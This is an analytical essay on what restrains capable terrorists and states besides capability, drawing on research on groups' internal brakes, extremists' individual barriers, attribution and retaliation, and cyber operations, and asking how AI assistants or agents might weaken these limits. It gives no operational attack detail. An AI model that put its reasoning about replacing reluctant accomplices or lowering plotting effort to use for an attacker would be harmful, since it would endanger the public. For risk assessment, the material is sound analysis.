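# What restrains capable attackers besides capability, and could AI remove those limits?

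## What counts as a bottleneck other than capability?

Many armed groups and hostile states do less damage than their skill, money and weapons would allow. Researchers who study terrorism, intelligence and sabotage have looked for the reasons in the groups themselves, in the security services that oppose them, and in the difficulty of getting several people to do something dangerous in secret. AI makes expert advice easy to get and can carry out long tasks with little supervision. That could matter a great deal if attackers mainly lack expert advice, but it matters less, or in a different way, if they lack something else.

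Few militant groups, if any, are as violent as they could be, as Busher, Holbrook and Macklin (2021) point out in *How the "Internal Brakes" on Violent Escalation Work and Fail*. Even violent groups routinely limit how much violence they use and against whom. Policing explains only part of this restraint in most cases, according to a report on the same research from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. Members also hold one another back, and *The internal brakes on violent escalation* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2019) sorts the ways they do this into types.

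### Capability and the limits that remain

Capability here means the explicit knowledge, tools, materials and money that an attack requires. (Writers on AI safety more often use the word for what an AI model can do.) A non-capability bottleneck is a limit that remains when an attacker has all of these. The attacker may be unwilling, afraid of exposure, unable to coordinate the people involved, or short of people it can trust.

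These limits are easiest to see in a sophisticated attacker, meaning a state service, a large armed group or an expert cell that already has much of the skill, money and equipment it needs. A lone beginner may fail through ignorance before reaching any other limit. AI companies have given beginners a good deal of attention. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the danger levels at which three leading developers promise extra safeguards. For chemical and biological weapons, the lower levels at Anthropic and OpenAI concern people with basic training or "novice" actors, and Google DeepMind's single level concerns actors with low to medium resources. Anthropic and OpenAI also have upper levels for experts and expert-backed teams, but the paper places state programmes beyond the scope of even those.

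An AI assistant answers questions and advises a person who acts, while an AI agent carries out a series of actions itself towards a goal that someone gave it. Advice can only add to what a person knows, but an agent might also take a person's place. Uplift is the improvement AI gives over what the same person could do with other available help, so it depends on the person as much as on the model. The same system could greatly improve a student's chances and add almost nothing to a state laboratory's. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), it is still disputed whether AI mainly helps people who already have expertise or mainly brings in novices.

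Tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn through practice and working with others and that written instructions do not fully convey, lies on the border between capability and other bottlenecks. It looks like capability because an attack may require it, just as it requires money. But a group cannot simply buy it. The group has to recruit somebody who has the skill, or keep a team together long enough, and privately enough, to learn it, so a shortage of tacit knowledge becomes a problem of recruitment, trust and exposure. AI may also shift this border, since Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge.

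### Harm as a product of three factors

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a simple model in which each of these limits has a place. They ask whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of war between great powers make catastrophe more likely as AI improves. For catastrophic terrorism they write:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

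The attempt rate is how often non-state actors try such an attack, the success rate is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and severity is the harm a successful attack does. Multiplying the three gives the expected harm. In an invented example, ten attempts a decade, with a one-in-five chance of success and 100 deaths per successful attack, would give 200 expected deaths a decade. The formula is old, and the US Department of Homeland Security has used a version called "threat × vulnerability × consequence".

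For each route by which conflict and AI might add to the harm, Kempkey and colleagues sketch a causal chain and break it into the three factors. They then judge from the literature and historical cases whether each factor would rise, without assigning numbers to the factors themselves. They express these judgements on the probability yardstick used by British intelligence analysts, which ties phrases such as "likely" to numerical ranges. "Highly likely" means they are confident that a factor would rise, though the rise could be very small. Every judgement assumes that the attackers get hold of capable AI, for instance through open-weight models, whose files are public, so anyone can run them without the developer's supervision.

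Unwillingness mostly lowers the attempt rate. Kempkey and colleagues note, for example, that a group that relies on a local population for recruits and resources risks losing both if it kills indiscriminately. Unwillingness can also reduce severity, since a group may choose a smaller attack instead. Exposure lowers the success rate when the authorities stop a plot, and the attempt rate when fear of arrest keeps people from starting one. A lack of tacit knowledge mainly lowers the success rate, because practice makes an attempt go better but doesn't affect whether people want to try.

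Coordination and trusted people are harder to classify. An operation that lacks the partners it needs may never begin, may fail partway through, or may go ahead in a reduced form, so Kempkey and colleagues let coordination affect all three factors.

Their ratings differ considerably by route. If AI helps with planning, they think it "likely or probable" that both attempts and successes will increase as agents improve, but they consider greater severity only a "realistic possibility". If AI helps with coordination between groups, they expect little effect soon, because distrust, ideology and rivalry would persist even if the technical side became easy. They consider later increases in attempts, successes and severity a realistic possibility, but with low confidence.

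Kempkey and colleagues also argue that knowing how to build a weapon has rarely been the only limit. Decades of freely available instructions did not produce a surge in sophisticated attacks. This is decent evidence about manuals, but it applies only partly to AI because, as they point out, a manual cannot answer follow-up questions. A human mentor can, but then another person knows about the plot. With an AI assistant, an attacker no longer has to choose between getting answers and keeping the plot from other people.

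### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much depends on where AI acts. Suppose that an attack succeeds only if a group is willing (chance 0.05), finds enough people it trusts (0.3), stays hidden until it acts (0.4) and has the knowledge it needs (0.2). All four numbers are invented, and they cover the attempt and its success together. If the conditions are independent, meaning that meeting one makes the others neither more nor less likely, the chances multiply:

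0.05 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0012

That is roughly one chance in 830. If AI made the knowledge certain, the last number would become 1 and the result would be 0.006, five times the original. If something instead made the group certain to be willing, the result would be 0.024, twenty times the original. Making a condition certain divides the result by that condition's old chance, so the result rises most when the least likely condition becomes certain.

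For a sophisticated attacker, the knowledge term might start at 0.9, so raising it to 1 would increase the result by only 11 percent. If an AI agent replaced some of the accomplices and raised the chance of having enough trusted people from 0.3 to 0.6, the result would double. But using AI could also make a plot easier to discover. If the chance of staying hidden fell from 0.4 to 0.2, the result would halve, a much larger change than the 11 percent gain from knowledge.

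In a weakest-link model, by contrast, the least likely of the four conditions sets the overall chance, which is 0.05. Making knowledge certain leaves that chance unchanged, while making willingness certain raises it fourfold to 0.2, where knowledge becomes the new limit.

Anterola and colleagues discuss an argument of this kind about biological weapons. It holds that even a large uplift on the steps that depend on information may barely raise the overall chance of success while the practical steps remain very unlikely to succeed. This is right in absolute terms, because a product of probabilities can't exceed the smallest of them. But making the information steps five times as likely to succeed still makes the whole attack five times as likely to succeed, however small the other probabilities are, and if the possible harm is enormous, that relative increase may matter more. Anterola and colleagues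 treat the reassurance as temporary because they think automation is also weakening the practical barriers.

An attacker who can meet a condition in more than one way is more likely to meet it, so the chances of the alternatives should not be multiplied together. If two independent routes each have a 0.2 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.36. A model that includes only one of them understates the risk.

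### Why real conditions are not independent

The product and the weakest link make different assumptions about how the four conditions are related. If every group that meets the hardest condition would also meet the other three, the chance of meeting all four is 0.05, which is the weakest-link figure. If nobody else will work with any of the groups willing to attack, the chance is zero. The same four numbers are consistent with any chance from 0 to 0.05, and the product, 0.0012, is the chance if the conditions are independent.

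In practice, the conditions affect one another. A larger team brings more skill but also more people who might talk. A group that expects to succeed is more willing to try. A team that manages one difficult step probably has the skill for the next. Anterola and colleagues therefore define each probability in their biological model for a particular type of attacker, assuming that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Multiplying these probabilities is then exact even if the steps aren't independent, but estimating them is harder than estimating each condition alone.

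Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected to the three-factor formula partly because it does not adjust for correlations among the factors. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give the clearest illustration. Suppose the chance of success varies from day to day, and an attacker strikes only when it reaches some threshold. A more patient attacker sets a higher threshold, and so attacks less often but succeeds more often. An analyst who estimates the attempt rate and the success rate separately misses that both depend on the attacker's choice of threshold.

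In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker has the resources for only one of two plans, which have chances of success of 0.3 and 0.6. With no further information, it picks the second and is certain to attack. If it can find out beforehand whether each plan would work, it attacks only when at least one would. The chance of an attack then falls from 1 to 0.72, but the chance of a *successful* attack rises from 0.6 to 0.72. Brown and Cox present this as a case of better information reducing the threat, which is right only if the threat is the chance of any attack, successful or not. A good adviser, human or artificial, might talk attackers out of hopeless plans and still leave the world more dangerous, even though there would be fewer attempted attacks.

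### Unseen cases

History offers a poor check on any of this. Unwillingness may well be the strongest limit, but it has the thinnest record, because a group that never seriously considered an attack leaves nothing to count, and one that considered it and dropped the idea seldom leaves much. START (2017), a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, separates plots that failed from within, through a mechanical mistake or a change of intention, from plots that outsiders foiled. The project behind that distinction covers 121 jihadist plots in the United States and 314 in allied countries between 1993 and 2017, according to CISAC's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States*. But such a list can include a change of intention only if somebody learned of the original plan. Busher and colleagues describe a wider bias in terrorism research towards cases where violence did escalate.

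Foiled plots, which the authorities stop before the attack, are better documented but partly secret. Petter Nesser of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment spent years compiling a chronology of them. In a keynote published by the University of Oslo, he said that the first details usually come from leaks or intelligence officials, that states can have an interest in slanting them, and that a case may look quite different once it reaches trial. He leaves out plots where the perpetrator, target and preparation are all uncertain. Even so, about half of the plots in Europe and three quarters of those in the United States never became attacks.

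*Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023), which presents a dataset that grew out of this work, similarly finds that counting only launched attacks would miss 58.2 percent of jihadist attack activity in Western Europe. Launched attacks suggest a shift towards small operations by individuals, but networks kept planning large ones that the authorities stopped. Someone who looked only at launched attacks could easily mistake the effect of policing for an unwillingness to attempt large operations.

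In *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023) found that common research designs can give different results depending on whether the researcher counts plots or attacks, and that adjusting for the strength of a state's security services does not solve the problem. The data are probably even less complete for state attackers since, as Bengio and colleagues note, information on how states use AI in chemical and biological work is often classified.

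Catastrophic attacks pose a different problem, since they are hard to hide but very rare. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) analysed 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They set aside the attacks of 11 September 2001, fitted several statistical curves to the largest of the remaining events, and repeated the exercise on many random resamples of the data. They estimated an 11 to 35 percent chance of at least one attack the size of 11 September somewhere in the world over the period. That is high enough to show that such an attack was not a freak event, but the range is far too wide to show whether a new technology had raised the risk by, say, a third. For sophisticated biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues put the modern base rate of success at effectively zero, so the estimates rest on expert judgement,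 with no outcomes to test them against.

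## Why do violent groups do less harm than they could?

Busher and colleagues use the term "internal brakes" for the ways members of a violent group restrain one another, such as talking each other out of attacks, disowning people who go too far or arguing over who counts as a fair target. They looked for these brakes in three British movements that differed widely in their beliefs and in how much violence they used.

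The jihadi case covered 2001 to 2016. It included al-Muhajiroun, a network that for years avoided direct association with terrorism, and a small group on the messaging service Telegram that pledged allegiance to Islamic State and tried to mount attacks in Britain. It also used speeches and private letters by al-Qaeda's leaders. The extreme-right case followed the British National Party (BNP) through the 1990s, when it was trying to win elections while struggling to control Combat 18, a violent offshoot the party had created as a defence against anti-fascists. The last case was the animal liberation movement from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s. Its activists broke into laboratories, damaged property and intimidated people, but never used lethal force.

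### Five kinds of reasoning

The researchers searched memoirs, magazines, court documents and earlier scholarship for moments when members defended a limit on violence or argued for a lower one. They sorted these moments by the reasoning behind them, which gave five "logics".

The most familiar restraint is strategic reasoning, in which members conclude that more violence won't work or will hurt them too much. The British National Party moved away from street violence partly because its anti-fascist opponents were better at it. In 1993 the party won a council seat in east London, which strengthened the members who wanted to concentrate on elections. Animal liberation activists reasoned similarly during an action when they warned a companion who was getting carried away that they would all be arrested.

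Moral reasoning concerns whether violence is right, regardless of whether it works. In 2013 al-Qaeda's leader drafted guidelines that listed people whom fighters must not attack, including the relatives of enemy combatants. Such rules are seldom absolute. When a rule forbids violence only until certain conditions are met, members who want more violence can argue that those conditions have been met. Some jihadis, for example, claimed that Islamic State's caliphate had supplied the authority required for a just war.

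A group's self-image can rule out certain kinds of violence before members consider strategy or morality, because they see such violence as something they don't do. When animal liberation activists described their laboratory raids, they emphasized the care they had taken not to hurt people or animals. Members can leave in disgust if their group commits violence that contradicts its self-image.

How a group defines its enemy matters because people find it easier to attack an enemy whose members all seem alike. Some extreme-right activists distinguished far-left militants from people who sold far-left newspapers, and attacking the sellers then caused the activists a moral crisis.

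Organisational reasoning covers the habits, skills and internal politics that a group builds up. Some of the more radical animal liberationists founded a magazine, *Arkangel*, to unite the movement, and moderates used it to criticise violent tactics. Combat 18 put so much energy into feuds within the extreme right that its violence turned inwards, a member was murdered, and the group fell apart.

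These restraints can fail, sometimes because of what the authorities do. In the early 1980s animal liberationists replaced many of their secret raids with mass daytime invasions of laboratories, which did less damage. Mass arrests and heavy sentences followed, as Busher and colleagues recount, and the movement moved back towards secrecy. Similarly, Combat 18 became more violent after the BNP's leaders banned it, as the party's moderates lost influence over the group. Members of al-Muhajiroun had long worried that illegal activity would cost the group its freedom to preach, but this worry gave way once Islamic State declared its caliphate and they wanted to look consistent in their support.

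Busher and colleagues did not try to measure how common the brakes are or how well they work. The brakes are also not a reliable guide to the level of risk. Frequent arguments against violence may mean that a limit is secure or that somebody is pushing hard to break it, and a public condemnation of violence may be meant for the police. The researchers make a good case that very different movements restrain themselves in similar ways, but we don't yet know how much of the gap between possible and actual violence this explains.

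### Supporters a group cannot afford to lose

The Provisional IRA, the main republican armed group in Northern Ireland's conflict, had both the ability to keep fighting and reasons to stop. Dowling (2024), in *Pulling the Brakes on Political Violence*, applies the same typology to its restraint before and after the Good Friday Agreement, the peace settlement of 1998. She identifies seven developments that mattered most:

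- a weakened capacity for armed struggle
- falling popular support
- new political opportunities
- a need to keep non-violent allies
- softer boundaries with outsiders
- the decommissioning of weapons
- more room for non-violent activism within the movement

Weakened capacity comes first on Dowling's list, so this is not a clear case of a fully capable group choosing peace. But a group that had kept up its campaign for three decades could presumably have continued at some level, and most of the other developments on the list concern how more violence would have hurt it politically.

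Concern for popular support also affected which tactics groups used. Busher and colleagues quote an IRA commander who claimed that the leadership decided against car bombs because losing public support would have been a political disaster. Veterans of Algeria's civil war similarly warned later jihadis that excessive violence could lose them public support. The hope of gaining support can even protect an enemy's followers. According to one historian they cite, the German Communist Party rejected terrorism in the 1930s partly because it hoped to win over ordinary Nazis.

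How strongly the risk of losing support restrains a violent group depends on how much the group needs that support. Kempkey and colleagues made the same point about groups that rely on a local population for recruits and resources. If AI reduced that need, for instance by doing work that now takes many volunteers, the population would lose some of its leverage. The group would still need shelter, money and political legitimacy, though, and a movement that wants to govern a territory will eventually need the people who live there.

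More skill does not always make a violent group more dangerous to the public. Busher and colleagues discuss research on the IRA which found that brigades with more technical expertise killed fewer civilians and more of their intended targets. AI might therefore change who is harmed, as well as how many, when a group has supporters to lose.

Groups that don't seek what the terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw called an "earthly constituency" should be least restrained by the risk of losing public support. Busher and colleagues think such groups are rare. Even among jihadis, whom they might have expected to be indifferent to public opinion, some of al-Qaeda's leaders worried about it a good deal. The rare exceptions still matter because they may carry out the worst attacks.

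### Why individuals stop short

In *Why Radicalization Fails*, Simi and Windisch (2018) draw on long interviews with individual extremists about their lives to describe five barriers between extremism and mass-casualty violence, meaning attacks such as bombings and shooting rampages that could kill many people. An earlier version, *Recruitment and Radicalization among US Far-Right Terrorists* (Simi, Windisch and Sporer, 2016), counts how many of 34 American white supremacists met each barrier. None of the 34 had carried out a mass-casualty attack, although 30 counted as violent extremists.

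| Barrier | What held people back | People, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass killing as counterproductive | Their group thought it would attract the police and repel potential supporters | 6 |
| Preference for interpersonal violence | They admired fist fights and thought killing from a distance cowardly | 11 |
| Changes in focus and availability | Drugs and alcohol took over their lives | 12 |
| | Children, partners or jobs took up their time | 13 |
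| Internal conflict | Fights within and between groups wore them out | 15 |
| Moral apprehension | They could not justify killing people they saw as innocent | 18 |

The 2016 version sorted the barriers into four groups and also counted eight people who lost faith because of their comrades' hypocrisy. Most of the 34 faced more than one barrier.

Heavy drinking encouraged spontaneous assaults but made planning harder. The person who came closest to a mass-casualty attack had no history of violence. Another said he had never really wanted to kill anyone, but he had once tried to hit somebody with a truck. One man carried a bomb into a church intending to use it, but lost that intention when he saw the people inside and realised what it would do to them.

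That case is hard to explain by a lack of capability. The counts are weaker evidence. People explaining their past may prefer to credit conscience than admit incompetence, and Simi and colleagues set out to find barriers within the process of radicalisation, so they would not have listed a lack of technical skill even if it mattered. They also had no comparison group of people who had attacked. Having children kept eight of the 34 from going further, but as the researchers note, it did not stop the couple who carried out the 2015 attack in San Bernardino, California.

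The Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *Why does radicalization usually not lead to terrorist violence?* describes a study of 206 jihadists and right-wing extremists in Europe and North America, half of whom had been involved in terrorist violence. The researchers coded 159 variables to compare the two halves. Extremists with low self-control or access to weapons were more likely to have been involved in violence. Those who were raising children were less likely to have been involved, as, more surprisingly, were those who belonged to an extremist group.

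Whether members of a group were more or less likely to commit violence depended on what the group wanted them to do. Membership was a risk factor where the group presented violence as the only legitimate and effective method, as Islamic State and al-Qaeda do, and protective where the group also valued recruitment, fundraising or elections. Many extremists were also unwilling to organise terrorism because it tends to end in death or a long prison sentence. Cautious people may choose less violent groups in the first place, so the group may not be what restrained them.

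Exposure to violent extremists also does not reliably produce more of them. In *Radicalization's Core*, Derfoufi studied politically active British Muslims who had experienced the supposed causes of radicalisation and had met violent extremists, yet rejected terrorism. He argues that their radical politics made them more resistant to political violence.

### Has skill been the real limit?

By contrast, Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that capability has historically constrained mass-casualty attacks more than motivation has, because anyone can want to cause mass harm but planning and carrying it out takes knowledge. His best example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995. Aum had money and plenty of motivation but repeatedly failed at the technical work. Klempner works for Alice, an AI trust and safety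 company, and has a professional interest in the risk.

Aum is good evidence that skill can be the limit once a group is determined to use an exotic weapon, but we can learn little from it about how many groups are that determined. Klempner's general claim looks doubtful for simpler attacks. A shooting rampage takes far less expertise than a biological weapon, yet few extremists attempt one even where guns are easy to get. Simi and colleagues cite a count of 11,999 terrorist incidents worldwide in 2013, fewer than the 14,196 homicides in the United States alone that year. If motive were plentiful and only skill were scarce, we would expect many more crude attacks.

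Klempner also argues that each time the effort a plot requires doubles, roughly half of the would-be attackers drop out. By that rule, if 80 people would persist at some starting level of effort, 40 would persist at twice that effort, 20 at four times and 10 at eight times. An AI assistant that cut the effort from eight times the starting level to four would double the number who persisted, from 10 to 20, without making anyone more hostile.

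I think this is the most useful part of his case, though it weakens the distinction between motive and capability. People will go to only so much trouble, and help can bring an attack within that limit. This surely isn't true of everyone, since the man in the church stopped for a reason other than difficulty. The limit also matters least for sophisticated attackers, whose skill already keeps the effort down.

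Klempner's argument and the research on restraint overlap most on lone attackers. He cites a study of people involved in lone-actor plots and attacks between 1990 and 2012, which classed 52.9 percent of them as socially isolated, and he expects AI to act as the partner or mentor they lacked. Isolated attackers also had nobody to object to their plans. Busher and colleagues expect most organisational brakes to be weaker in groups with poor leadership, or in movements that deliberately leave individuals and small cells to act alone. Conscience, children and fear of prison can still restrain a person acting alone. But if isolated people have been held back mainly by the lack of a competent partner, AI would help the attackers whom other people are least able to stop.

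### Could AI make people willing?

AI can change opinions. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein and colleagues tested articles on 8,221 Americans. About 24 percent of those who read no article agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47 percent of those who read real foreign propaganda and 44 percent of those who read versions written by GPT-3, a model that is now very old.

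*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade people in conversation, in experiments with 76,977 participants and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions increased persuasiveness by up to 27 percent. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

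The same ability can pull people away from extreme beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had an AI model talk with 2,190 Americans and argue against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

All three teams measured answers to survey questions, which participants could change without risk or sacrifice. Moving from belief to violence is a much larger step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one sympathiser in 100,000 goes on to attack. A campaign that won a million new sympathisers would then add ten attackers, but only if the new sympathisers were as committed as the existing ones, which they probably wouldn't be. Ten capable attackers would still be a serious matter, but we can't tell from these experiments whether the campaign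 would add ten or none.

There is also a good argument that radicalisation is too social to automate easily. People radicalise among friends, rivals and relatives, and they ignore or reinterpret most of what strangers tell them. Interviews by Simi and colleagues fit this well. White supremacists described joining for acceptance, excitement or protection from bullies and rival gangs, and the most effective recruiting tool was music. Of the 20 who described the turning point that led them to join, 14 mentioned both friends and entertainment, while only seven mentioned disillusionment with society.

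A chatbot might supply some of the acceptance that a group provides, though it cannot bring someone to a party or stand beside them in a fight. A lonely person may not need much more than that acceptance. Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend, but this does not establish that the chatbot made him more willing to do it.

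Extremist groups already use AI to produce and translate propaganda, but so far there is little evidence that this has brought them many more attackers. Their propaganda now competes for attention with far more material, much of it also written by AI. Some movements may lose authority by relying on AI, especially those whose followers look to recognised religious teachers.

Members of a group who want more violence already search scripture, history or just-war theory for reasons to relax a moral limit, so AI may not have to start by converting anyone. A persuasive model could help these members produce reasons quickly and answer each objection. It could help the moderates just as much, so the result would depend on which side used it more and whom the other members trusted.

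AI could also make some people willing to attack by giving them something to be angry about. In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, after writing that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. Four days earlier somebody had fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Job losses, surveillance and harmful automated decisions may give many more people a grievance. Hardly any of them will attack anyone, for the reasons already given. Treating critics of AI as potential terrorists would be unfair and would probably add to the anger.

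### Acting without the members who would object

I suspect the greater danger comes from people who are already willing to use violence. When a plot needs several participants, each of them can refuse, so a violent minority often cannot act until it has persuaded some of the others. If an AI agent could do part of the work, the minority would need to persuade fewer people.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each member of a group of 20 has a 10 percent chance of being willing to join a particular attack, independently of the others. If the attack needs five people, the chance that enough are willing is about 4 percent. If AI reduces the requirement to two, the chance rises to about 61 percent, although nobody has become more violent. In a real group, members influence one another, so willing people may cluster in one faction that could have acted anyway, or a respected moderate may hold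 back everyone at once.

Such a change would weaken some brakes much more than others. Busher and colleagues distinguish brakes that apply while a movement plans its campaign, while members plan a particular action, and during the action itself. The minority could skip many of the planning discussions, and fewer companions would be present during the action to tell anyone to stop. The movement would also have less chance to intervene beforehand, because fewer members would know about the plan. It could still disown or punish those responsible afterwards, which might deter people who cared about its opinion.

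Distance could also weaken restraint. Busher and colleagues draw on the sociologist Randall Collins, who argues that most people find face-to-face violence very hard to carry out. Someone who sent an AI agent to do harm remotely might never have the experience that stopped the man in the church. But distance would put off some of the men Simi and colleagues interviewed, because they thought it dishonourable to hurt people without facing them, and AI would have little appeal for someone who joined for the fighting.

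AI agents might also help leaders who favour restraint. If these leaders needed fewer recruits, they could turn away the hot-headed ones and would have less unplanned violence to control. This would work only if the agents respected the leaders' limits more dependably than human followers do, and if the leaders, rather than the violent minority, decided how to use them.

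## What holds back states that could do far more damage?

An armed group can scatter after an attack. A state cannot, because it has territory, an army and an economy that its victim can strike in return. Fear of retaliation therefore restrains even a state that has every weapon it needs. A simple product gives the punishment it should expect:

expected punishment = chance that the victim identifies the attacker × chance that the victim responds × severity of the response

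Attribution means establishing who carried out or ordered an attack, and it determines the first factor. A state might attack because it expects to stay anonymous, or because it expects the victim to identify it but do little in response.

Besides retaliation, a state that attacks risks escalation into a war that neither side wanted. A covert weapon can also do damage that its makers never intended. And an attack may use up something the state would rather save for a real crisis, such as secret access to an enemy's computers.

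### Would a state give terrorists a nuclear weapon?

A state that wanted to attack anonymously could give the weapon to somebody else. The fear that a hostile government would do this with a nuclear bomb helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argue that no sensible leader would try it. Their argument runs as follows:

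1. Using terrorists makes sense only as a way to avoid retaliation. A leader who didn't fear retaliation could launch the weapon directly.
2. Investigators usually identify the group behind a very deadly attack. They have done so for 73 percent of high-casualty attacks, and for 97 percent of attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally.
3. The group would lead investigators to its sponsor. Few states sponsor terrorism, most groups have only one or two sponsors, and in 2013 Pakistan was the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.
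4. The sponsor could not hide by picking an unfamiliar group, because it would trust its survival only to a partner it had worked with for years.
5. The victim would retaliate with devastating force.

If all this is right, giving terrorists a bomb is about as suicidal as using it openly. Suppose investigators have a 95 percent chance of identifying the group and a 90 percent chance of then tracing it to the sponsor. The sponsor's chance of facing retaliation that could destroy the regime is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86 percent, compared with near certainty after a direct attack.

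The attribution figures come from conventional attacks and are much lower for less deadly ones. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, notes that researchers identified the attacker in only 40 to 45 percent of all terrorist attacks. Lieber and Press explain the difference by saying that governments search harder when more people have died. They also credit ordinary intelligence work more than laboratory analysis of the bomb. Their Belfer Center brief from the same research, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, mentions intercepted calls, informants and tips from allies. Governments would probably search even harder after a nuclear attack.

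Doubt about who sponsored an attack may not protect the sponsor from retaliation. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism?* recounts a hypothetical case from Lieber and Press in which Hezbollah uses a nuclear bomb against Israel. They find it hard to imagine that uncertainty about Iran's role would stop Israel from retaliating harshly against Tehran. A victim needs only enough confidence to act, which may be much less than a court would require.

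A more serious objection is that terrorists might get a weapon without any leader deciding to give them one. Leah points out that the argument assumes the material comes from a state, when it might come from an individual such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) accepts that deliberate transfer may be unlikely, but not that the wider danger is small. Threats of retaliation may persuade a government to guard its stockpile better, but they do little to deter a thief or disloyal official who doesn't expect to be caught.

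Lieber and Press make a strong case about deliberate transfer, which is all they set out to explain. Their third step also depends on how few states have nuclear material. It would be less reassuring for a weapon that many states and groups could make, because investigators would start with more suspects.

Leah adds a reason for caution that doesn't depend on attribution. A government that gave a group nuclear weapons would also give it power and status, and might find the group much harder to control afterwards.

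### Speed, intensity and control

Most covert attacks are far smaller than a nuclear explosion, so the victim's response is less frightening. States still get less from them than one might expect. Maschmeyer's 2021 article *The Subversive Trilemma* attributes this to the way such operations work. It defines subversion as secretly exploiting weaknesses in a system of rules to turn the system against its owner. Cold War spies did this to institutions, and hackers do it to computers.

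Subversion looks attractive because the attacker stays hidden and uses the victim's own systems to do the damage. But staying hidden takes effort, and discovery usually ends the operation, since the victim can arrest the spy or repair the software. Maschmeyer argues that attackers therefore face a trade-off between speed (how quickly an operation produces its effects), intensity (how severe and widespread those effects are) and control (over both the target system and what happens to it).

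A hurried attacker learns less about the target and makes more mistakes, which reduces its control over the operation. Doing more damage requires wider access, so there are more places where somebody might notice the intrusion. Avoiding unintended damage takes extra time and usually means attacking fewer or less sensitive targets. An attacker can maximise at most two of speed, damage and control, and even then the third may suffer badly enough to ruin the operation.

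Maschmeyer tested the theory on five operations against Ukraine that investigators attribute to Russian-sponsored hackers. He chose a case in which the limits should have been weak, because Russia was a leading cyber power with spies inside Ukrainian institutions. Four of the operations show the trade-off well:

| Operation | Time taken | Intensity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election interference, 2014 | 3 months | Severe but small in scale | Partial disruption, which Ukraine reversed within 20 hours |
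| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Severe and large in scale | Disruption, which Ukraine reversed within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Most severe and large in scale | Partial disruption, which Ukraine reversed within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Moderately severe, largest in scale | Lasting destruction of data, with unintended damage elsewhere |

He judged that the first three had negligible strategic value. NotPetya did much more damage, but its makers lost control of whom it harmed.

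The 2016 operation is an awkward case for the theory, since it took the longest and had the shortest effect. Maschmeyer can explain this by the operation's greater ambition, but a theory with three variables that trade off against one another can explain almost any outcome afterwards. Its one firm prediction is that operations will not score highly on all three, and five cases are only a small test of that.

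Healey (2022) objected in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* that the view that cyber operations have limited usefulness ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) accepted in his reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, that cyber operations can be used in many strategic contexts, but argued that they become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. A state has the strongest reason to do damage in a crisis, when it has the least time to prepare.

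A state that prepares an attack in advance has a reason not to launch it too early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that secret access would be worth 100 in a crisis and that the chance of such a crisis is 20 percent. Keeping the access is worth 20, so the state shouldn't use it up on an attack worth 10. If AI let the state replace the access using resources worth 5, it could attack now and still have access in reserve.

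Better defence could weaken this restraint too. If the victim had a 60 percent chance of finding the access before the crisis, keeping it would be worth only 8, and the state would do better to use it immediately. AI that finds intruders would still help the victim overall, but it might make some attacks happen sooner.

### What Stuxnet cost

The best-studied covert cyber operation is Stuxnet, a computer program that the United States and Israel used to sabotage machinery at an Iranian nuclear enrichment plant. According to Maschmeyer, it took about five years to develop. It spread far beyond the plant, apparently by accident, and a Belarusian antivirus company discovered it in 2010.

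Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) compares the costs and benefits of Stuxnet for both sides and disputes many analysts' view that the attack proved cyberspace favours the attacker. According to the estimates summarised in Slayton's *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. Most of the cost on both sides was skilled labour.

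The attackers needed to understand an industrial process as well as the computers that ran it. Much of this knowledge is tacit, so gathering it took expensive and risky human espionage. The attack caused a delay of less than three months, according to Slayton's policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*. Slayton also thinks the attack probably made Iran more determined to enrich uranium and encouraged it to develop its own cyber operations.

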